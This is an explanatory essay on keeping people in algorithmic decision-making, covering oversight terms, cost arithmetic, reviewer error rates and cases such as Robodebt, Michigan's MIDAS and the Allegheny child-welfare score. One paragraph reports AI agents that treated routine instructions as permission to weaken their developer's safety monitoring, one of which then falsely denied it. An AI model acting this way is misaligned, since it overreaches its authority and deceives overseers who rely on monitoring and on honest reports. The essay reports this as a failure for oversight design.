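# Why keep people in algorithmic decision-making? Machine failures, cost and complementary strengths

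## What does keeping a person in the loop mean, and what reasons are given for it?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer system to make or recommend a decision about a person or a case. Public agencies use such systems to judge claims for benefits, hospitals to read scans, banks to grant credit and employers to sift job applications. The system need not involve artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers both programs that follow fixed rules and those that learn from data, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

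Organisations that adopt algorithms for making decisions often keep a person somewhere in the process. Some expect this to make decisions better or cheaper, some want a human being to answer for the result, and some are required to do it by law. Whether the person makes any difference depends on what they can see and do, which is hard to tell from the usual terms, such as "human in the loop".

### In, on and out of the loop

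A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions before they take effect. A human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can step in. When nobody does either, people are out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, set out an early version of this scheme, which distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that fire by themselves but that an operator can override, and weapons that need no human input.

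The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives civilian examples. In its example of a person in the loop, a system extracts data from the documents in a benefits claim, checks them against other records and drafts a decision, which an official validates and signs. A bank's system that blocks suspicious payments, with an analyst who can release them, has a person on the loop. Software that runs a building's air conditioning from sensor readings has nobody in the loop. The European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI use the first two labels and also "human in command", which refers to the people who set a system's purpose and limits without looking at individual cases.

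The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with an operator on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. No such weapon existed yet in 2012. Human Rights Watch classed an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets as merely automatic, but had a similar doubt about its supervision, because the operator has about half a second to veto and few operators are willing to challenge the machine. Human supervision can also be weak in an office. Police officers in Durham, England, made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed a computer program's risk score. The EDPS attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Frequent agreement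 alone does not prove this bias, since officers would also often agree with a good tool. But if a person accepts an output merely because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated.

*Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), uses a wider definition. It counts anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including the person on the loop and someone who only rubber-stamps the result. The professors chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers think, but they call it misleading because people also design the system, choose its data and act on its conclusions. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the system's task is defined. A lift without an operator has no human in the loop if its task is only to move the cabin, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing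 a floor.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor itself, which comes from control engineering. In a remotely operated robot, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the movement changes the next readings. An engineer can route this loop through a human operator. A decision about a person usually has no such loop, because information arrives from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. In everyday English, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, on the understanding that they will normally do nothing. The phrase can therefore describe either a person whose instruction the system needs or one who only receives its results. Wilson and colleagues call using this ambiguity to make a product look safe "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

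The engineering half of the objection is a little overstated. An agency can use complaints and corrections to improve the next version of its system, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a question about whether EU institutions do this. Wilson and colleagues accept that this kind of learning forms a real loop, but it improves later versions and doesn't protect people whose claims are being decided now. The other half of the objection, that the phrase conceals what the person does, holds whether or not the metaphor is apt. Wilson and colleagues propose asking more plainly whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction, and whether its suggestion arrives before or after the person has formed a view.

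### Three ways to share the decisions

Suppose a hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 claims to decide. Its machine decides 5% of them wrongly, and each wrong decision costs 1,000 euros, whether the agency pays someone who is not entitled or refuses someone who is. (A real agency would assign different costs to the two mistakes.) With no person in the loop, the machine makes 500 wrong decisions, which cost 500,000 euros in total, or 50 euros per claim.

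The agency can let its officials decide with the machine's advice. A reviewer, the person who checks a recommendation and can change it, then reads all 10,000 files, 500 of which have wrong recommendations. Departing from a recommendation is called an override. Overriding a wrong recommendation with the right decision saves 1,000 euros. A false override, which replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, loses the same amount. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would save only 500,000 euros, so on these figures reading every file saves money only if it costs less than 50 euros per file.

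In another arrangement, the machine decides and a person can stop it. The system sends out payments and refusals automatically while a supervisor watches for trouble. This takes far less staff time than checking every decision. A supervisor might well notice that refusals have tripled overnight, but is unlikely to notice one wrong refusal among thousands of letters.

The agency can also use deferral, a rule by which the machine passes some cases to a person and decides the rest. The EDPS recommends this for welfare claims whose circumstances are unclear, for instance where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and warns that a system will defer cases only if someone has built in a mechanism for it. The hand-over must also leave the person time to act. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot formally handed control to a human, but did so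 less than one second before impact.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make these differences precise in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, using a tool from the theory of computation. They model the system as a program that can pause and ask a human a question. A question counts as real only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs; the option to stop the program does not count.

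- With no real questions, the person does "trivial monitoring" and can only let the program run or halt it.
- With exactly one real question, whose answer is the final output, the person takes an "endpoint action".
- With more than one, the two sides pass the work back and forth, which the paper calls "involved interaction".

A route planner, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

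Chiodo and colleagues then look at three common designs for working systems: the machine recommends and a person decides, a person accepts or corrects the machine's output, and people take the cases that the machine cannot do reliably. None of these designs goes beyond an endpoint action or provides for a person to abort the task without correcting it. The missing option to abort matters for staffing, because a reviewer has to be as good at the task as the machine to correct a decision, but only has to recognise that something is wrong to stop it.

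### Three practical arguments

The first practical argument is that people can catch machine failures. A program cannot reliably detect when a case falls outside what its designers foresaw, and even one that calculates high uncertainty will continue unless someone has programmed it to stop. People have other information and make different mistakes, so they can catch failure modes (recurring ways a system goes wrong) that the program's own checks miss.

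Cost is a separate reason to keep people in the loop, and it would hold even if they caught no errors. Under partial automation, a machine does part of a task and people do the rest. This can cost less than using only people or only machines if the routine work is cheap to automate and the rest is expensive. Crootof and colleagues note, for example, that keeping a clerk to type customers' details into a program is sometimes cheaper than building an interface that customers can use themselves.

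One reason given for keeping people in the loop is that their strengths complement those of machines. On this view, people bring creativity, intuition and a grasp of context, while machines bring speed, scale and consistency, so people should do the creative work and machines the administration. Similarly, the Australian Bureau of Statistics automated labour-intensive steps in its household budget survey so that its specialists could spend their time on more valuable work, according to datos.gob.es.

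All three reasons have critics who accept their premises. Crootof and colleagues agree that machines are better at repetitive tasks and people at analysing context, but they deny that combining the two yields the best of both. The combination adds its own faults, such as bungled hand-overs, poor training and information lost at the interface. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The EDPS limits the argument from machine failures by holding that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault, which its owner should fix before using it.

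### Nine roles for the person

The practical arguments for keeping a person in the loop are that it makes decisions better or cheaper. Crootof and colleagues found nine roles that lawmakers may want that person to fill, most of which serve other purposes.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example | Does it serve accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate for a patient who refuses blood transfusions | Yes |
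| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Only in a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains a refusal of parole | No |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A judge passes sentence, even if a program predicts reoffending better | No |
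| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor answers for a treatment that software suggested | No |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | An official signs off results as a formality | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in an automated truck | No |
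| Interface | Link the system to its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software | Indirectly, through better inputs |

MIDAS, a system that the US state of Michigan used to look for unemployment insurance fraud, illustrates why a person may be needed in the corrective role. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked and, if they didn't answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The gap supports the argument from machine failures only loosely, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and the 44% error rate suggests that review often misses errors.

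The roles call for different powers. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One who is there to take the blame need only be present. If a law or manual requires "human oversight" without specifying the role, nobody can tell whether the oversight works. Leaving the role open also makes it easier to present one role as another. Crootof and colleagues observe, for example, that professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that the machine needs someone to catch its errors. That may be true, but better software would also address the problem, which people making this argument rarely mention.

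### Better than what?

People who agree that accuracy is the goal can still interpret the same result in opposite ways, because they compare it with different things. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, distinguishes two standards. Augmentation means that the person and machine together perform better than the person alone. Synergy means that they perform better together than either does alone.

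One study in their review used the same interface and the same machine accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73% and the two together 69%. The pair did 14 percentage points better than people alone, which counts as augmentation, but 4 points worse than the machine alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the machine 73% and the pair 90%, which meets both standards.

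The conclusion drawn from a body of research can reverse depending on the comparison used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The right standard depends on whether the machine could decide alone. Where it may not, for legal, ethical or safety reasons, augmentation is the fair test, because *M* is not an option. Where the machine could do the whole job, synergy is the test, since without it one would use whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose the benefits agency's officials would get 800 of the 10,000 claims wrong without the machine and 600 with it, while the machine alone would get 500 wrong. The combination passes the augmentation test, because the machine spares claimants 200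 mistakes, but it fails the synergy test, because review adds 100 wrong decisions and 100,000 euros in costs, not counting the reviewers' pay.

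## Which machine failures could a person catch?

The knowledge a reviewer needs to catch a machine's mistake depends on how the machine failed. Often the program runs without an error message, so reading its output carefully is not enough.

### How machines go wrong

Statistical systems learn from past cases, so they can fail on new cases that differ. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that such systems quickly lose accuracy as the population changes. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. Programs with hand-written rules have a similar weakness. When the US created special unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's MIDAS system could not process some kinds of suspected fraud in the new claims, such as false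 documents, because nobody had programmed it to (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). To notice such a failure, a person needs to know which cases the designers had in mind and what has changed since.

Even when nothing has changed, a system can fail on rare cases because it has few earlier examples to learn from. Its owners may not notice these mistakes if they judge it by average accuracy. If ten of the hypothetical benefits agency's 10,000 claimants are in some unusual situation, the machine can get all ten wrong and still be 99.9% accurate. A person may not have seen such a case before either. A surgeon whose patient has an extremely rare condition, for example, has to work out why the usual treatment works and whether the same reasons apply.

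Designers who cannot measure what they care about often choose a substitute, or proxy. A finding of fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, which payroll records don't show. MIDAS counted an unanswered questionnaire as proof of that intention. The system's performance figures won't reveal a bad proxy, because they are calculated using that proxy. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know the real aim and compare the case with it.

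A sound rule also gives wrong results when the code or the data contain a mistake. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the state's unemployment agency sent fraud questionnaires and notices for Kristen Mendyk to an address she said she had left. She didn't reply, and the agency took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. Several later letters came back undelivered. Mendyk admitted misreporting her wages, but an official who saw the returned mail would have known that her failure to reply wasn't evidence of fraud.

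Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can fabricate content because they produce text that is likely to follow from what came before, and a made-up reference can fit as well as a real one. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had invented, and in *Mata v. Avianca* a judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars. Lawyers for Avianca, the airline being sued, had noticed the problem when they searched for the decisions and could not find them. To catch such fabrications, a reviewer also needs access to a source other than the model.

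AI agents carry out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions in between, and they can take an instruction further than the person who gave it intended. No instruction lists everything it does not permit. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. A supervisor therefore needs to know what the person who gave the instruction wanted, and needs a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the agent's account.

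### The broken leg

Sometimes the program works as intended but its data lacks the deciding fact. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that compared experts' judgement with formulas. Suppose a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on this record gives a 90% chance that Glotz will go this Friday. Somebody who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg will put the chance near zero.

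Recht sets out the mathematics behind Meehl's argument. Put everyone with the same recorded data *x* into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group for whom the outcome happens. A formula gives everyone in the group the same prediction *p*, so its average score for the group is

*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0),

where S(*p*, 1) is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome happens and S(*p*, 0) the score when it does not. The best *p* therefore depends only on *q* and on the method of scoring. If the score is the squared error, the best prediction is *q* itself, which is 90% for Glotz. An expert who has the same data cannot beat this on average, however experienced they are. In practice, the formula's estimate of *q* may be poor or out of date, which gives the expert an opening. Otherwise the expert needs a further fact, such as the broken leg, that separates this Friday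 from the rest of the group.

Meehl did not think that broken-leg cases entitled experts to override formulas freely. He warned that people see such exceptions too often, and that an expert's feeling that a case is different should be given no weight until someone has checked how often such feelings prove right. If the expert does worse than the formula even in those cases, Meehl advised ignoring the expert.

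The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for an override to help. The benefits agency's machine makes 500 wrong recommendations and 9,500 correct ones. Suppose a warning sign appears in 40% of the files with wrong recommendations and 5% of those with correct ones. If officials override the machine whenever they see the sign, they correct 200 mistakes but make 475 new ones. There are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only if the sign is more than 19 times as common among the wrong recommendations as among the correct ones. A fact as decisive as a broken leg would easily meet this threshold, but an official's vague sense that something is off probably would not.

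### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody looks for the missing facts. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using an automated process to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and the department compared these reports with tax office data. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided a person's yearly income by 26, and the system automatically raised a debt if the result differed from what the person had reported.

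A student might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stop working, claim benefits and correctly report no income. Averaging gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights on benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the public inquiry, makes the same point. Averaging assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

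A caseworker with the student's payslips could have seen the mistake at once. But the scheme was partly meant to save labour costs, according to a case study by Clarke, and recipients had to find documents for income they had earned years earlier. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman as saying that this "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to individuals. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in July 2023, found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). The department therefore issued debts based on incorrect data without any review.

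The scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

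Bringing back the caseworkers might not have been enough. People outside the department caught the error. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, and the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Yet the department kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. A tribunal member could correct one person's debt, but other people were still affected by the same error because those in charge of the rule did not change it.

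### MIDAS

Michigan made a similar error with wages. MIDAS, which began operating in October 2013, spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of that quarter, according to an earlier opinion by the same District Court, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at once.

When pay and benefits seemed to conflict, the claimant had 10 days to answer the system's questionnaire online or 14 by post. If she answered but ticked certain multiple-choice options, the system still found fraud, even if she stated that she had not meant to give false information. It usually made these decisions at night. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. According to the District Court, Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she had not seen the questionnaire in her online account, faced a demand for 7,095 dollars in benefits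 and 28,380 dollars in penalties. She could have appealed within 30 days, but many claimants learned of the findings against them only after the deadline.

In August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing 62,784 unappealed fraud findings involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer started and an investigator then handled (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The state refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's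 Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

In most of the reversed cases, MIDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as intentional fraud. A caseworker could have asked the claimant for an explanation, or asked the employer for the claimant's wages for each week.

Shared rules and data help explain why so many findings were wrong even when staff took part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on these cases, attributes 72% of the reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. Staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees", or decision rules, as the computer. The agency's consultants had also advised it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. A person who applies the machine's rule to the machine's data will mostly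 repeat its mistakes, so the 44% reversal rate is weak evidence of what an official with better information and more freedom could have done.

The same consultants had recommended that the system only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the decisions. Under the consultants' proposal, an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have discouraged overrides. According to the District Court's 2021 ruling in the same case, one of the agency's lawyers testified to having recommended against the decision rules for fraud, without success. The director switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The staff had noticed a pattern across many cases, as a person on the loop might, but their warning came almost two years after MIDAS went into use.

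### One rule, thousands of cases

Officials working without a machine also make mistakes, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case it applies to. Suppose many officials decide the agency's 10,000 claims, and each gets 5% wrong independently of the others. They will make about 500 errors, and 95% of the time the total will be between about 455 and 545. Now suppose one rule decides all the claims, with a 5% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 500, but there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 decisions will be wrong.

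Real cases lie between these extremes. For *N* cases, each with a probability *p* of error, the variance of the total number of errors is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*],

where *r* is the correlation between the errors in any two cases. With no correlation, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the expected total) is 22 errors. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 219. Average accuracy therefore gives little idea of how bad a failure could be when one system decides everything.

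Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two officials each err independently on 5% of claims, both will be wrong on only 0.25%, but running the same faulty program again gives the same wrong answer. The harm tends to fall on the same kind of person each time. Under Robodebt, people with irregular earnings could not hope that a different official would judge their next case more sensibly.

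This argument for keeping people is weaker if their errors are also correlated. Officials share training, manuals and targets, and Michigan's staff worked from the same rules as the computer. An error in a shared rule is also easier to trace than hundreds of officials' separate misjudgements. Once somebody finds it, the system's owner can fix the rule and reopen the affected cases.

### Would people have done better?

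People are also inconsistent and biased, so officials would not necessarily make fewer errors than a machine. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break the terms of their parole. As Recht recounts, Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. He then compared the results with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for the sum. Predictions that a man would break it were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum gave a prediction for everyone.

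Later research mostly supports Burgess. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons, published in 2000, in which formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%. Experts do worse partly because they are inconsistent. If an expert gives different answers to two identical files, at least one answer must differ from the best prediction. But Meehl was asking about experts and formulas that have the same information, so these results don't show that an official who can telephone the claimant adds nothing.

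Many of the failures also have better remedies than a reviewer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) concluded that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of Robodebt's problems. Before sending any letters, the department could have tested income averaging on past recipients whose fortnightly earnings it already knew. Michigan could have dropped the rule that treated silence as fraud, which would have protected every claimant at once and cost less than having an official check each finding. Monitoring and retraining help with outdated statistical models, a database search can expose an invented court decision, and denying an agent access to its monitoring settings prevents it from weakening them.

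Facts that nobody thought to record are harder to test for. Designers can add a question to the form once they know a fact matters, but somebody first has to discover that it does. In Michigan's interim count, 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and obtained information it had not had before.

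## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer who knows a fact that the machine lacks may not use it. Reviewers overlook mistakes and also overturn correct recommendations, so even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the overall result worse.

### The reviewer's break-even

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of its *N* cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the correct recommendations (the false-override rate). The number of wrong decisions after review is

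*N* × [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

Without review it is *N* × *e*, so review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The hypothetical benefits agency's machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 claims. A reviewer who catches 40% of them corrects 200. If the same reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, that adds 285 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 585. The reviewer would add as many errors as they correct at a false-override rate of about 2.1% (200 out of 9,500). At a rate of 1%, the agency would have 105 fewer errors than with the machine alone, worth 10.50 euros per file before reviewers' pay.

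The limit depends on how often the machine is wrong. If it were wrong in 20% of claims, the same reviewer could spoil up to 10% of the correct recommendations without doing net harm. If it were wrong in 1%, the limit would be 0.4%. The limit also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a disease is three times as bad as ordering a needless test, a doctor who looks for missed diseases can order up to three needless tests for each disease found without doing net harm, so the limit triples.

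In studies that measured this, people rejected between about two fifths and two thirds of the machine's wrong advice. Fewer studies provide the data to calculate how often people reject correct advice, although that rate matters more when the machine is accurate.

### Call workers who saw past a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a computer score from 1 to 20, which used welfare, criminal and health records to estimate how likely it was that the child would later be taken into care or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

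Some scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries made certain inputs read as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the county introduced the score.

The workers used the score. Among cases that warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% once they had it. But they often departed from the score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, since the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

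Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the cases that the system marked as mandatory by mistake without investigating them, but they did the same with 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, so much of that 43% reflects a general readiness to close cases. Some of those closures may have been sensible even where the score was right, because workers also had to consider recent investigations and the county's limited staff.

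De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the caller's account, and they could look up the correct figures in the county's records themselves. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. The score came without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they needn't look at the records. Because the study is retrospective, it cannot separate these influences.

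### Overrides that made decisions worse

People do worse when they have little to add to the machine's data. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 Americans online in June 2018 and asked each to estimate the chance that each of 25 real defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Everyone saw a short profile with the five facts that a statistical risk score used, plus the defendant's race and gender. Some also saw the score.

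The researchers graded each estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect answer earned 1.

| | People alone | People shown the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Defendants wrongly rated more likely than not to offend or abscond | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped participants, but departing from it made their predictions less accurate. Among those who saw it, 64% did worse than the score and 24% did better. More confident participants tended to do worse, and how accurate people thought the score was had no detectable relation to its actual accuracy on their cases. They also raised the estimate above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones, partly because they counted prior convictions that the score had already taken into account.

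Lay people reading a paragraph of text are a poor stand-in for judges, but studies of professionals from the same period found similar problems. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and managers could overrule it. Staff stayed in their jobs about 15% longer after the test was introduced. Managers who more often chose a yellow or red applicant over a green one hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers who had similar applicants. If the managers had been acting on something useful they saw in interviews, their hires should have stayed longer.

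Courts are harder to study because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this by using the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges, some of whom release many more people than others. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Those judges appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

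An average over all reviewers would hide that minority. A court or agency that tracked each person's overrides could give more freedom to those whose overrides help, much as Meehl advised testing experts' hunches before trusting them. It would need many cases per person to tell skill from luck, and it would have to define a good decision. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many public decisions balance risk against other aims, so a more accurate prediction need not produce a better decision. A judge who releases a risky defendant because that person would lose a job in detention has not necessarily made a mistake.

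### Automation bias

The opposite fault is automation bias, which includes both acting on wrong advice (errors of commission) and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it (errors of omission). Researchers have known about automation bias in aviation and medicine for decades. In a 2004 study of mammograms, cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

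In a trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when a good system deteriorates (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 participants in Germany to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI assisting them had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third set and none of the last. In the last set, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

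Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, so they rejected 58% of the wrong advice.

In the first set, the machine alone would have scored 90%. Participants got about 1.9 recordings in ten wrong, compared with the machine's one. Even if they never caught that one error, they must have overturned more than 9% of its correct recommendations, and if they did catch some errors, they must have overturned even more. A reviewer who catches 58% of the errors of a machine that is right nine times out of ten would do no better than the machine alone if they also overturned 6.4% of its correct recommendations. These participants therefore rejected too many of the machine's correct recommendations and also accepted too many of its errors.

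One proposed remedy is to make people judge the case before they see the advice, so that it cannot anchor them. Half the participants did this, but it didn't help overall. In the last set, their final answers were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four sets, and from the second set on, these unaided answers were more accurate than the final answers participants gave with the AI's help, so people were abandoning correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which leads Schlicker and colleagues to suggest tentatively that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements.

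This conflicts with an earlier result. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a 2019 follow-up by Green and Chen, tested several ways of presenting risk scores to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. In both settings, predictions were most accurate when people made their own before seeing the score. The results probably differ because the scores in this experiment were more accurate than the participants throughout, so anything that got people to combine the score sensibly with their own estimate would raise accuracy. Neither judging first nor any other format in the experiment made people better at telling when the score was wrong.

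Judging first may be more useful if the official's first answer affects the decision. An agency could record that answer and send any disagreement with the machine to a second official, so that the first could not quietly switch to the machine's answer. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, and it would add the cost of a second official to the time the first already spends on an independent judgement.

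The heart-sound trial was small, the participants had no patient in front of them, and the sets always came in the same order. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems do. The last set is hard to interpret because the mismatched pictures may have confused participants as well as warned them. But real doctors would face fatigue, time pressure and subtler failures, which would tend to make errors harder to catch.

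### Rare errors

People are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a target in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing an accurate machine's decisions is also looking for something rare, because few of the decisions are wrong.

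When errors are rare, it is also hard to notice that a machine has got worse. In the heart-sound trial, the system went from nearly always right to always wrong, yet only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly. A smaller decline would be even harder to notice. An official at the benefits agency who reads 50 files a day will see two or three wrong recommendations. If the machine's error rate doubles, the official will see five, and could easily mistake the increase for chance. Across 10,000 claims, however, the errors rise from 500 to 1,000, which the agency could detect by carefully rechecking a random sample. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers, not only doctors, to monitor systems.

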